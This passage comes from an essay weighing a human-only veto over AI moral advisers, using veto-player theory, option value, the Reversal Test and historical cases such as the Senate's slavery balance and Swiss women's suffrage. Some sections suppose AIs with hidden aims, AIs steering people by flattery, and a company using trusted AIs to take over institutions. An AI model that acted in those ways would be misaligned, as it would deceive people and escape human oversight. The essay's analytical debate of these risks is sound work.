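1. AIs could become more virtuous than people, as well as much more intelligent and much faster.
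2. How good the future is depends on hard moral questions, which people left to themselves will probably get wrong.
3. AIs that reflect carefully are more likely to find the right answers or, if there are none, a fair compromise between the values people would hold after reflection.
4. When human and AI judgement conflict, the AI will therefore usually be right.
5. A human veto matters only when the two conflict, so it will usually make the decision worse.

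Two claims support the first premise. One is that current models already seem friendlier and more reflective than most people. The other is that developers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution shaped human character with no regard for morality. For the second premise, Bentham's Bulldog points to population ethics, where philosophers disagree about which theory is right. On one theory, adding any happy life makes the world better, while on another it does so only if the life is happier than some threshold. The best world on the second theory might have only about 1 per cent of the value possible on the first.

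If there are no moral truths, the third premise relies on compromise. The AIs would work out which theories people would hold after ideal reflection and give each theory a share of the influence, as in a parliament. A commenter on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, doubted that the necessary data exist. The commenter had voted for Brexit, was tired of wrong explanations of that vote, and did not see how even a superintelligence could infer anyone's true values from it.

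If the first three premises are true, the fourth looks plausible, but the fifth does not follow from it. In the original example, the body refuses 36 proposals, of which 24 are good. The council is right in two-thirds of its conflicts with the body, yet the veto still does more good than harm if a bad change does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good. Being usually right is not enough if the council's rare mistakes are very harmful or impossible to undo.

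Carlsen, though, is far more reliable than an adviser who is just usually right. If 99 of every 100 moves he chose were good and the amateur had the error rates of our unassisted body, the amateur would veto about 30 good moves and 0.6 bad ones per 100. The comparison is fair for an adviser that reliable, because a bad move would have to do nearly 50 times as much harm as a good one did good for the veto to break even.

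But we know how good Carlsen is from the results of thousands of games, and a moral adviser would have no comparable record to look up. We can also assume that Carlsen is trying to win. If his opponent might have bribed him, even an amateur could usefully stop him from giving away his queen, though not from losing in a subtler way.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this. The essay recommends handing over decisions only after strong evidence shows that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy and have made good decisions where less is at stake. Until then, it recommends that humans decide in consultation with AI. The argument is therefore against a permanent veto over AIs that have passed these tests, and its strength depends on how good the tests are. To test philosophical skill, the essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks. Another reader posted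 a criticism of the essay that they had asked an AI system to write. It called verification a fatal problem because, without agreed answers to moral questions, there is nothing to check an AI's answers against.

A system could also pass every test and go wrong later. One commenter feared that a company might build virtuous AIs, wait until society trusted them, and then use its control over them to take over every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a company would presumably not be virtuous, but the commenter was worried about what would happen after the tests.

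The essay's own safeguard against power grabs is to let the leading companies' AIs decide only when they all agree. This makes each AI a veto player. If three AIs each independently refused one good plan in ten, together they would block 27 per cent of good plans. Bentham's Bulldog evidently thinks protection against capture is worth losing some good decisions, so the disagreement with supporters of a human-only veto is about who should do the checking.

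Even a perfectly reliable adviser might have no right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they should be the boss. On this view, overruling people wrongs them even when the decision is correct, so a veto has value the break-even formula leaves out. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, and observes that nobody wants a popular vote on cancer treatments. But a long reflection differs from choosing a cancer treatment because it would have to decide what society should aim for, while most people already agree on the aim of a cancer treatment.

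### Do people resist the corrections they most need?

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that, whoever is more accurate overall, a human veto would be most likely to block the reforms that mattered most. On this argument, people have already made the moral changes they found easiest to accept, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they do not want to correct.

The selection effect is probably real. A society that finds it easier to give up cruelty to dogs than cheap meat will give up the cruelty first. In the filter model, the body would then block more than 30 per cent of the remaining good proposals, and that share would rise as the easy reforms ran out.

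But a steered conclusion could meet just as much resistance. If advisers led a council, one plausible step at a time, to a monstrous view about which minds matter, people who had not followed those steps would be appalled, and the veto exists to let them act on that reaction. We cannot tell from resistance alone whether a change is good or bad, since people have fiercely resisted both, as slaveholders did with abolition and Soviet peasants did with the collectivisation of their farms, which ended in famine.

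Strong resistance may still be useful evidence, depending on how often each kind of proposal provokes it. Suppose 40 of the 80 good proposals and 16 of the 20 bad ones meet strong resistance. Then 71 per cent of the strongly resisted proposals are good, compared with 91 per cent of those that meet little resistance. Resistance is a warning sign here, but most of the resisted proposals are good.

Now suppose the advisers steer people by flattery, offering conclusions they would like to believe, such as that digital minds enjoy being worked without rest. People might then strongly resist 60 of the good proposals and only 5 of the bad ones. Of the proposals they strongly resisted, 92 per cent would be good, compared with only 57 per cent of those they welcomed. An unassisted body that relied on its own discomfort to decide what to block would therefore block mostly good proposals.

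Bentham's Bulldog is right only if something like the flattery case is typical, while supporters of the veto are right only if people recoil mainly from bad conclusions. Neither side can show this without already knowing which proposals are good. Asking who is resisting and what they stand to lose might help. Owners of digital minds have a financial reason to oppose protecting them, so their opposition is weak evidence that the protection is wrong. Opposition from people with nothing to lose would be stronger evidence, though they might simply find the idea strange.

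### Imposing conclusions or arguing for them

If the AIs reach conclusions that most people reject, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, see two options. Society could force everyone to obey those conclusions, an option they call illiberal. Or the AIs could propose policies and defend them in public, with no special power to enact them. Goldstein and Salib favour liberal institutions, but doubt that the liberal option would achieve much, because an AI with very unusual ideals might struggle to convince people.

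A human-only veto adds a hurdle to the liberal option. AI advisers can propose anything, but they have to persuade a council and a legislature, and then people who have had no help from AI must decline to block the result. Whether the extra hurdle is useful depends on whether Goldstein and Salib are right to doubt that AIs can talk people into strange moral views. If they are right, the legislature will refuse such views anyway and the new veto will be absorbed, meaning that it blocks nothing more. But experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AIs might be able to do this, at least for a while, in which case winning a public debate is weak evidence that a view is right.

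Goldstein and Salib would also place less value on the good changes that a veto blocks. They do not think the case for liberal institutions depends heavily on moral progress, because markets can make people better off even when traders are selfish. This makes *b* smaller in the break-even formula, so a veto is easier to justify. But markets respond only to those who can buy and sell. If the law treats digital minds as property, their interests affect prices only as far as their owners care about them, and the benefit of changing that law could be very large. Goldstein and Salib favour legal rights for AIs with their own goals, but an unassisted body could block those rights, and the AIs would have no vote.

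## Is keeping the status quo the safer mistake?

The break-even formula includes the harm of bad changes and the benefit of good ones, but not whether people can correct a mistake afterwards. Supporters of a human-only veto can argue that this omission matters, because people can still adopt a good change after the unassisted body has blocked it, but would be stuck with an irreversible bad change that it let through. A body biased towards the status quo would therefore tend to make mistakes that people can correct later.

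### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out a version of this argument while studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, independently in the same year, found that the chance to learn more gives people an extra reason to put off a permanent decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea with two periods. In the first, a government can develop a piece of land, or leave it wild and decide again in the second. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in future.

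Let *P* be the later benefit if the land is preserved and *D* the later benefit if it is developed. A government that waits and learns the truth can choose the better option, so it expects *E*[max(*P*, *D*)], the average of the larger benefit. A government that waits but learns nothing must choose by the averages, so it expects only max(*E*[*P*], *E*[*D*]). The first figure is never smaller than the second, because choosing case by case can't do worse on average than making the same choice in every case. The difference is the option value of waiting, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

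Suppose the council proposes to give digital minds political rights that nobody could later take back. The change has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, with a gain of 1, and a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly, with a loss of 3. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. Waiting a year reduces the value by 5 per cent. If people learn during that year whether the change would turn out well, they will adopt it only if it would, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a year later, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19.

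The option value is the difference of 0.57, and all of it comes from learning. Fisher says of his own model that being able to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A veto that delayed the change without any learning would make society slightly worse off.

### How fast would an unassisted body learn?

In this example, waiting a year is better than adopting the change now if the chance of learning the truth during that year is above about 1.8 per cent. This threshold is low, which seems to favour the veto, but the best policy depends on a difference in probability that nobody could measure. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, people should adopt the change at once, whereas at 2 per cent the same reasoning for waiting applies every year, and they would wait 50 years on average.

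New evidence is also useful only if it could change the decision. With these stakes, the change is worth adopting if it has a more than 75 per cent chance of being good. A study that would move the estimate from 80 per cent to either 77 or 85 would not change the right decision.

By waiting, members of an unassisted body could see whether the advisers' earlier predictions came true, and human scientists might find out more about digital minds. But if AI produces most of the new evidence, the council might learn the truth in a month while the members, unable to check that evidence, stay as uncertain as before. A change needs everyone's consent, so the option value of the veto depends on how quickly its holders learn, however much others know.

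Some critics of the long reflection fear that a long pause would make everybody worse at learning. They argue that war and commerce have rewarded groups that understood the world and punished those that did not. Without such pressure, beliefs might spread because they are fun to hold or because believers shun anyone who disagrees. If the economy stopped growing, people could get more only by taking it from others, and they would use moral arguments to justify their claims. Migration could still show which societies people prefer to live in, unless the rules of the reflection capped the population of the most attractive countries to stop them from dominating the rest.

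This objection applies more to a general halt to growth than to a veto. Ord wants most technology and ordinary life to carry on during the reflection, and a body that blocked only a few irreversible steps would leave most competition in place. It is also unclear how much people learn about morality from competition, since it has rewarded conquest and slave trading as well as clear thinking. Still, if the body blocked so much that research slowed, it would reduce the learning that makes delay worthwhile.

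### The victims of delay

The loss may be far greater than 5 per cent a year. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that present society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which much of society shares responsibility, as with slavery.

One of his arguments resembles MacAskill's point about Aristotle and slavery. Almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots, so the present one probably has them too. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but still crucified people.

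Williams's other argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about animals, prisoners, the distant poor or something nobody has thought of. If someone is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophic, the chance that all 15 are acceptable is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. Williams thinks a full list of practices would be much longer.

Williams rejects the idea that a society could protect itself by doing as little as possible. Such a society would fail the people it had a duty to help, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. He wants faster intellectual progress, for which he would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war, and a society flexible enough to change quickly once it sees its mistake. Adding a veto can only reduce this flexibility or leave it unchanged.

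People can adopt a good change to the law later, but it can come too late for some of those the law affects. If an owner deletes a digital mind this year, protection passed next year does not help it. In the land example, people at least enjoy the wild land while they wait. If Williams is right, waiting may mean another year of serious wrongdoing. In the political rights example, delay is not worthwhile if it loses more than 75 per cent of the value, even when people are sure to learn the truth within the year. If they have only a one in ten chance of learning it, the limit is 23 per cent.

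But Williams's arguments don't identify the catastrophe, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular proposal would end one or start one. He points out that on many questions a society can go badly wrong in either direction, for example by fighting too many foreign wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. A steered council could cite him in support of almost any reform. He also addresses the article to fellow moral realists, and an anti-realist might deny that a whole society can do wrong by standards it has never held. Anyone who accepts the premise, though, can't assume that keeping the present law is harmless.

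### Would the members also refuse the opposite change?

When members refuse a change, it is hard to tell whether they have a good reason or just prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes asking whether they would favor the opposite change. For example, most people who think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent would not want everyone to be less intelligent either. They must then believe that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and below it. Few of the possible levels can have that property, so they should be able to explain why the present one does. If they can't, they are probably showing status-quo bias.

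A member who opposes more protection for digital minds could take the same test by asking whether owners should be free to do things to these minds that the law now forbids. A member who rejects that change too would have to believe that present law is about right. This would be a strange coincidence, since property law developed around land, animals and tools, long before anybody built a digital mind.

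Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes meet the challenge. The metric system may be better than American measures, but switching could cost more than it is worth. Risk can also be a good answer, but only if the possible bad surprises outweigh the possible good ones. A member who fears that protection would grow into irreversible political power has an answer of this sort.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test to check whether transition costs or risks explain a refusal. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everybody slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone puts the poison back. Hardly anyone would want to put it back, which suggests that the higher level of intelligence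 was desirable all along.

The same scenario applies to digital minds. Suppose a new tool made it easy for owners to mistreat them, and the members approved a law that restored the old level of treatment. If the tool then became obsolete, the law would leave the minds better treated than they were before the tool appeared. Members who would not repeal the law then have a reason to support similar protection now, even if the tool never appears.

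The test checks for bias in people's judgement, so it can miss structural bias. A council at 6 and an unassisted body at −1 both pass, because neither thinks present law is ideal, yet together they keep the law at 0.

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for things that vary by degree, and say it is less conclusive for very large changes. Turning digital minds from property into legal persons may be a single large jump. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suggest, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it.

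Some philosophers defend a preference for what already exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, as well as for the amount of value it contains. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has more. The new children don't make up for the loss of the first.

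Nebel applies this principle to the Reversal Test. Raising or lowering human intelligence might damage existing ways of life that people have reason to preserve, so someone could reasonably oppose both. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh that reason. The principle also applies only to what is valuable, not to existing injustice.

Cohen's principle therefore can't settle whether to protect digital minds. If they suffer, treating them as property is an injustice that nobody has reason to preserve, but whether they suffer is part of the dispute. The principle would be more useful if the council concluded that humanity should gradually give way to a larger number of happier digital minds. On Cohen's view, a human veto body could reasonably prefer the status quo because its members valued humanity itself, without having to show that the replacements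 would be less happy.

### Laws whose effects change

Blocking a change to a law preserves its wording, but its effects may still change. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this policy drift. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) describes a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and could then avoid state regulation just by preventing Congress from changing the clause. While the law stayed the same, fewer and fewer people shared their medical risks through insurance.

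Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the simpler example of a minimum wage that loses value because nobody raises it in line with prices. They conclude that "authoritative inaction does not preserve the status quo". They write that drift is most likely when there are many points at which somebody can block an update. Policy can therefore be highly stable in Tsebelis's sense while people's lives change greatly.

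Suppose the law first classed digital minds as property when they were simple programs that could barely hold a conversation. Twenty years later, the same words might cover minds that remember their past and beg not to be deleted. Owners who profited from this would only have to persuade one veto player to keep blocking any change to the law. AI advisers could also exploit this drift. If they wanted a change that would happen unless a law prevented it, they could steer people toward it by encouraging the unassisted body to be cautious.

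Officials can also change what a law does by reinterpreting it, and Hacker finds that people who want change turn to reinterpretation when they can't get new laws passed. Judges with AI advisers might decide that an old ban on cruelty to "sentient creatures" applied to digital minds. The unassisted body would have nothing to veto, because nobody would have proposed a new law. A strict veto might therefore lead people to pursue moral change through decisions that the veto holders can't block.

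Legislators can prevent some drift by making a law update itself, as when benefits rise automatically with inflation. Protection for digital minds could rise automatically as they passed more tests of sentience. But if AI systems designed or marked the tests, the body would have agreed in advance to results that its members couldn't check.

Drift does not always last. As the harm it does grows, the people harmed organise and demand reform. Of the four main American cases that Galvin and Hacker study, health care and welfare eventually got major new laws, while labour law and disability insurance did not.

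### Mistakes that the veto protects

A bad change that gets past the veto becomes the new status quo, which the veto then protects. Suppose AI advisers steer everyone into accepting a law at 6. The council and the legislature later realise what has happened, and their ideals fall to 2 and 3. They could agree to lower the law to anything above 0. But the members of the unassisted body are slow to change their minds, which was supposed to protect people from steering and now helps keep the bad law in place. If they still like the law at 6, they will refuse every change. If they move to 5, the law still can't fall as far as 4.

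If the members were instead the first to notice the mistake, their veto would not help them correct it.

Williams criticises the American ban on alcohol for a similar reason. Congress put the ban itself in the Constitution, so later majorities who had seen the results could not end it without the much larger majority needed for another amendment. Congress could instead have sought an amendment that allowed it to ban alcohol by ordinary law. Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it decide to keep it.

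Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes the same for major new laws and institutions, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. One of its examples is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

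A sunset clause would help with the law at 6. If that law expired and policy returned to 0, the council at 2 would accept any replacement between 0 and 4. The legislature at 3 and the body at 6 would too, so the three could agree on a more modest law. But the same clause would let a body at −1 end a good law by refusing to renew it. Structural status-quo bias remains under a sunset clause, because the fallback takes effect when the players disagree.

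If only new laws expired, the old law that treats digital minds as property could stay in force without anyone approving it again. Thomas Jefferson, whom Forethought quotes, thought that every law should expire after 19 years. Under that rule, the unassisted body would have to approve the present law on digital minds as well as any replacement, but some default would still have to apply if nobody agreed.

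### Which changes should wait?

The option-value argument supports blocking irreversible commitments, but it gives much less support to blocking reforms that people could later undo. Suppose the change again has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 3, but people can repeal it after a year. A bad change would do only 5 per cent of its harm, or 0.15, before repeal. The table shows what each choice is worth.

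| What people learn in a year | Irreversible change, adopted now | Irreversible change, after waiting | Reversible change, adopted now | Reversible change, after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, whatever they do | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| The truth, but only by trying the change | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Waiting is better only if the change is irreversible and people can learn about it without trying it. Many moral reforms don't meet both conditions. For example, people may have to live alongside legally protected digital minds for a while to find out how that works, and if the body with the veto refuses even a trial, another year of waiting may teach them very little.

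Irreversible commitments can also favour the status quo. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it. A body that could veto only irreversible commitments could have blocked that amendment but not an ordinary law against slavery.

Such a body would need a way to decide what counts as irreversible. A council that wanted to avoid the veto would call its proposals temporary, and members who disliked a proposal would call it permanent. The text of the law wouldn't settle this, because a law that is easy to repeal on paper may create a large group of people who will fight to keep it. If a law gave digital minds the vote, for example, they would probably vote against repealing it.

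Splitting a proposal into parts might help. Deleting a digital mind is irreversible, but pausing and storing it may not be, so a temporary ban on deletion would keep options open. Giving digital minds the vote might close some off. Members who wanted to keep options open would therefore have reason to approve the ban and reject voting rights, even if they doubted that digital minds could suffer.

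## What have real vetoes done to moral reform?

The council, the legislature and the unassisted body are invented, but governments have had real vetoes for centuries. Political scientists have tested whether more veto players mean fewer reforms. People have also used vetoes to block moral changes that most people now think were right, and others that most now think were wrong.

### Do divided governments pass fewer reforms?

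In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his theory on laws about working hours and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He treated each party in government as a veto player and expected coalitions of parties with very different views to pass fewer significant laws, and the evidence fitted this expectation. Ganghof reads the results as showing that the most divided coalitions passed about one labour law fewer than single-party governments did. The whole sample contained only 75 such laws, an average of five per country, so one law is a fairly large difference.

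But Ganghof points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found mixed results in a much larger test, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They used more than 1,000 country reports to record about 5,600 social, economic, labour and tax reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, the distance between the parties in power made no detectable difference to the number of reforms.

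Disagreement between governing parties did make a difference in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed closely to 14 when they were furthest apart. In other coalitions, some governing parties could be outvoted, or the government needed votes from parties outside it. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that every governing party has a veto. An unassisted body with a binding veto would be like a party in a minimal winning cabinet, since nobody could go ahead without it.

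Governments also introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. This fits the theory's prediction that veto players can agree on more changes when they all dislike the status quo, though a recession is easier to recognise than a moral mistake.

### Why divided government seemed not to matter in America

The United States looked like a counterexample. The theory predicts fewer major laws when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, because the veto players are further apart. But in *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of major laws passed under divided and unified government.

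Tsebelis replied that Mayhew's unified governments were not really unified. A senator can hold up a bill by filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end, and since 1975 it has taken three-fifths of the Senate to stop one. The minority party had held at least 40 of the 100 seats since 1979, so a major bill needed some of its votes even when the other party held the presidency and both chambers. A bill with that much support from both parties would usually survive a change of president. On this account, divided government adds little to the obstacle that the filibuster already creates.

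The reply is plausible, but it came after the result. Another explanation is that Mayhew's list mixed laws of very different importance. William Howell and colleagues sorted American laws more finely by importance in 2000 and found that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30 per cent. It had no substantial effect on laws in the next tier, and trivial laws became more common. If moral reform works the same way, an unassisted body could look harmless in a simple count of approved changes while blocking the few that mattered most.

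### What happened when Europe removed vetoes

The Single European Act of 1987 removed vetoes on many questions in the Council of Ministers by replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, followed 5,183 proposals for binding European laws made between 1984 and 1994. They estimated that a proposal needing unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long to decide as one that needed only a qualified majority. They controlled for policy area and type of law, but governments may still have kept unanimity for the questions they found hardest.

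Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He studied 1,262 proposed directives, which are laws that set a goal and let each country decide how to meet it. Between 1974 and 1978, when every government supposedly had a veto, the median wait fell from 1,177 days to 236. After 1987, more than four-fifths of new directives came under majority voting, yet the wait and the backlog both grew.

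The two findings are compatible because the Single European Act removed some obstacles to decisions but added another by giving the European Parliament a formal role in many of them. Schulz and König estimate that Parliament's role nearly quadrupled a proposal's wait. They report that Golub also found that majority voting sped decisions up and Parliament's involvement slowed them down. For most of this period, a unanimous Council could still override Parliament, so even a body without an absolute veto can cause long delays.

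Preferences mattered as well as rules. Golub dates the slowdown to 1979, when Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister and began a long fight over Britain's payments to the European budget. The rules had not changed, but Britain's preferences had moved further from those of the other member states.

Governments also kept seeking agreement after they lost their vetoes. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* (2018) found that, on average, more than three quarters of the laws that needed only a qualified majority passed with no government voting against or abstaining. If a council similarly tended to seek consensus, an unassisted body might keep much of its influence after its formal veto ended.

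### Are constitutions with more vetoes harder to change?

Constitutions are closer than labour laws to the principles a long reflection would settle, and most are deliberately hard to amend. Research on 103 democracies finds that countries rarely amend their constitutions if many bodies must agree or the required majorities are large. Where amendment is easy, some countries do it often and others hardly ever. This pattern fits veto players theory, which covers only whether change is possible, and it is stronger for amendments that experts on each country rated as important.

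*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014) argues that a country's formal amendment rule predicts change less well than its amendment culture, meaning whether it is used to revising its constitution or treats it as nearly sacred. The paper measures culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution. But countries often keep the same amendment rule when they write a new constitution, so this measure may partly reflect the effect of the old rule.

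If culture does matter, the founders of an unassisted body could not predict the body's effect from its voting rule alone. Even with identical powers, members who saw refusal as a last resort would act differently from members who saw themselves as guardians of tradition.

### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

Ganghof has a more basic complaint about this research, which is that researchers can explain almost any outcome if they are free to decide who counts as a veto player and what each one wants. Giuliano Bonoli, for example, studied a pension reform in which the British government made concessions although no other body could have stopped it. He explained the concessions by splitting the government into several veto players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have realised that their original plan would be too expensive or lose too many votes.

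Preferences are just as hard to determine. Tsebelis's study of labour laws used experts' ratings of each party on a general left-right scale. Such a rating doesn't show a party's position on overtime. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory, so passing the test is weak evidence for it.

This criticism affects any estimate of how much difference a particular veto makes, though not the proof that an extra veto can never enlarge the winset. Founders of an unassisted body would have to guess its members' views on questions nobody has yet asked them.

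An unassisted body might refuse the council's proposals even if its members were chosen because they share the council's values. Ganghof's example is German tax policy, where politicians and constitutional judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But politicians also have to balance budgets and win elections, so they keep making exceptions. The judges don't have to do either, and the court became an important veto player even though the parties had chosen its members.

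A veto can also stop mattering when all parties come to favor the same change. After the United States cut taxes on companies and high earners in 1986, many other countries followed. Australia's Labor government and New Zealand's Labour government cut theirs about as much as Thatcher's Conservatives did. Ganghof argues that finance ministers of all parties had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. The Australian Senate could have vetoed the cuts, but having this extra veto player no longer made a difference. A convincing moral argument, whether or not it is correct, could make a human-only veto irrelevant in the same way.

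Tsebelis also assumes that veto players accept any change they like better than the status quo. Opposition parties sometimes refuse such changes because the government would get the credit. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger represent this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the farthest a new policy can be from a player's ideal and still be accepted, divided by the status quo's distance from that ideal. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. Suppose the unassisted body's ideal is 1, present law is at 0 and the body's ratio is 0.6. It would then accept only laws between 0.4 and 1.6, while with a ratio of 1 it would accept anything between 0 and 2.

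Members might behave this way if they thought that approving too much made them look like a rubber stamp. They would block some changes they liked, but they would also get better terms, since the council would have to offer 1.6 instead of 1.9.

### The slave states' veto

A count of laws does not show which are cruel and which are humane, so we have to look at particular cases to see how vetoes have affected moral reform. We begin with the most famous American defence of the veto.

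John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a former vice-president, feared that a majority of voters would always exploit the minority. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he proposed that each major interest should be able to block measures that harmed it. He called agreement among all these interests the concurrent majority. He denied that these vetoes would lead to paralysis, observing that jurors usually agree on a verdict because they know they must.

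The minority he had in mind was the slaveholding South. Enslaved people, who numbered nearly four million by 1860, did not count as an interest with its own veto.

The United States never adopted Calhoun's scheme, but the Senate worked somewhat like it. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1998 that a rough balance between slave states and free states gave each side a veto there, since every state has two senators. To preserve the balance, Congress tended to admit new states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri. The North had more people and so controlled the House of Representatives. In 1846 and again in 1847, the House passed the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed to it.

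The balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state with no slave state to match it. Slaveholders still had enough allies to protect their interests until 1861, when most southern senators left to join the Confederacy. Congress banned slavery in the territories in 1862, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it throughout the country in 1865, after the Civil War had killed more than 600,000 people.

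The Senate was not the only thing that kept slavery going. Most politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, believed that Congress had no power to abolish slavery inside the states, so the veto mainly protected its spread. Weingast also credits the balance with holding the country together for decades. Calhoun had promised this kind of benefit, and it was real, but enslaved people suffered most of the harm that came with it.

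The Senate once blocked a change in slavery's favour too. In 1844 Calhoun, then secretary of state, signed a treaty to annex Texas, where slavery was legal. Treaties need two-thirds of the senators voting, and this one lost 35 to 16. Some senators objected to slavery, while others feared war with Mexico or opposed the president for party reasons. Supporters then reintroduced annexation as a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber. It passed the Senate 27 to 25 in February 1845, less than nine months after the treaty failed.

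### Swiss men and votes for women

Switzerland can amend its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, its member states, agree. Until 1971 only men could vote in national referendums, so men had a veto over giving women the same right.

The Swiss government and both chambers of parliament supported women's suffrage before men voted on it on 1 February 1959. About 67 per cent of the voters said no, and only the cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva had majorities in favour. Men still held the same veto when they voted again on 7 February 1971, but their opinions had changed, and about 66 per cent said yes.

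Several things may have changed male voters' minds. Vaud and Neuchâtel gave women the cantonal vote in 1959, and Geneva did so in 1960, so men elsewhere could see that nothing terrible followed. In the late 1960s the government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage, which embarrassed the country and brought protesters to Bern. Younger men had also replaced some older ones. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but the experience of the cantons suggests that it helps if a veto over national change leaves room for local trials.

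The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden held out far longer. Its men voted on cantonal matters in an open-air assembly, and as late as April 1990 they refused to admit women. The Federal Supreme Court overruled them that November. Persuasion had worked in most of the country, but in this canton the change required a court that the men did not control.

### Citizenship by popular vote

Foreigners who want to become Swiss need the approval of the municipality where they live. In many municipalities, local citizens used to vote on each applicant, while the applicants themselves had no vote. Some of these municipalities used a secret ballot, which citizens cast after reading a leaflet about the applicant.

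The political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied about 2,400 of these applicants in 44 municipalities that used secret ballots. In a 2013 paper, they reported that applicants' country of origin mattered more than their language skills, education or how well they had settled in. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received a share of "no" votes about 40 per cent higher than similar applicants from richer parts of Europe.

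In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled against secret ballots on individual applicants for citizenship, because rejected applicants had a right to know the reasons and voters in a secret ballot could not give any. Many municipalities then moved these decisions to their elected councils. In a 2019 paper, Hainmueller and Hangartner compared naturalisation rates in about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and found that the rates rose by about 60 per cent after the switch. The increase was larger for the groups that had faced the most discrimination and in places where voters were more hostile to foreigners.

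This is the best evidence among the moral cases because it compares the same places before and after one change in who decided. The voters who had rejected applicants also elected the councillors, and the applicants still had no vote. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the councils behaved differently because they had to justify each rejection and a court could review it. In 2008 nearly 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to let municipalities return to deciding by ballot.

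An unassisted body could work under a similar rule, in which members give written reasons and an outside court checks that those reasons are relevant. But Swiss law already had standards for citizenship, so judges could tell when a council had ignored them. A body deciding whether digital minds have moral rights would have no such agreed standards.

### Two refusals of compulsory sterilisation

In the early twentieth century, many scientists, doctors and social reformers believed that governments should stop people with supposedly bad heredity from having children. More than 30 American states passed laws for this purpose, and officials used them to sterilise over 60,000 people.

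In 1905, Pennsylvania's legislature became the first to send a governor a compulsory bill of this kind. It would have let a panel of experts order operations on people in institutions for the intellectually disabled. The governor, Samuel Pennypacker, a former judge, vetoed it as cruel to "a helpless class in the community" that the state had promised to protect. The bill allowed whatever operation the experts thought safest and most effective, and Pennypacker remarked that the surest method would be to cut off the patients' heads. He added that scientists who had spent their lives on one subject could lose sight of broader principles and sometimes needed restraint.

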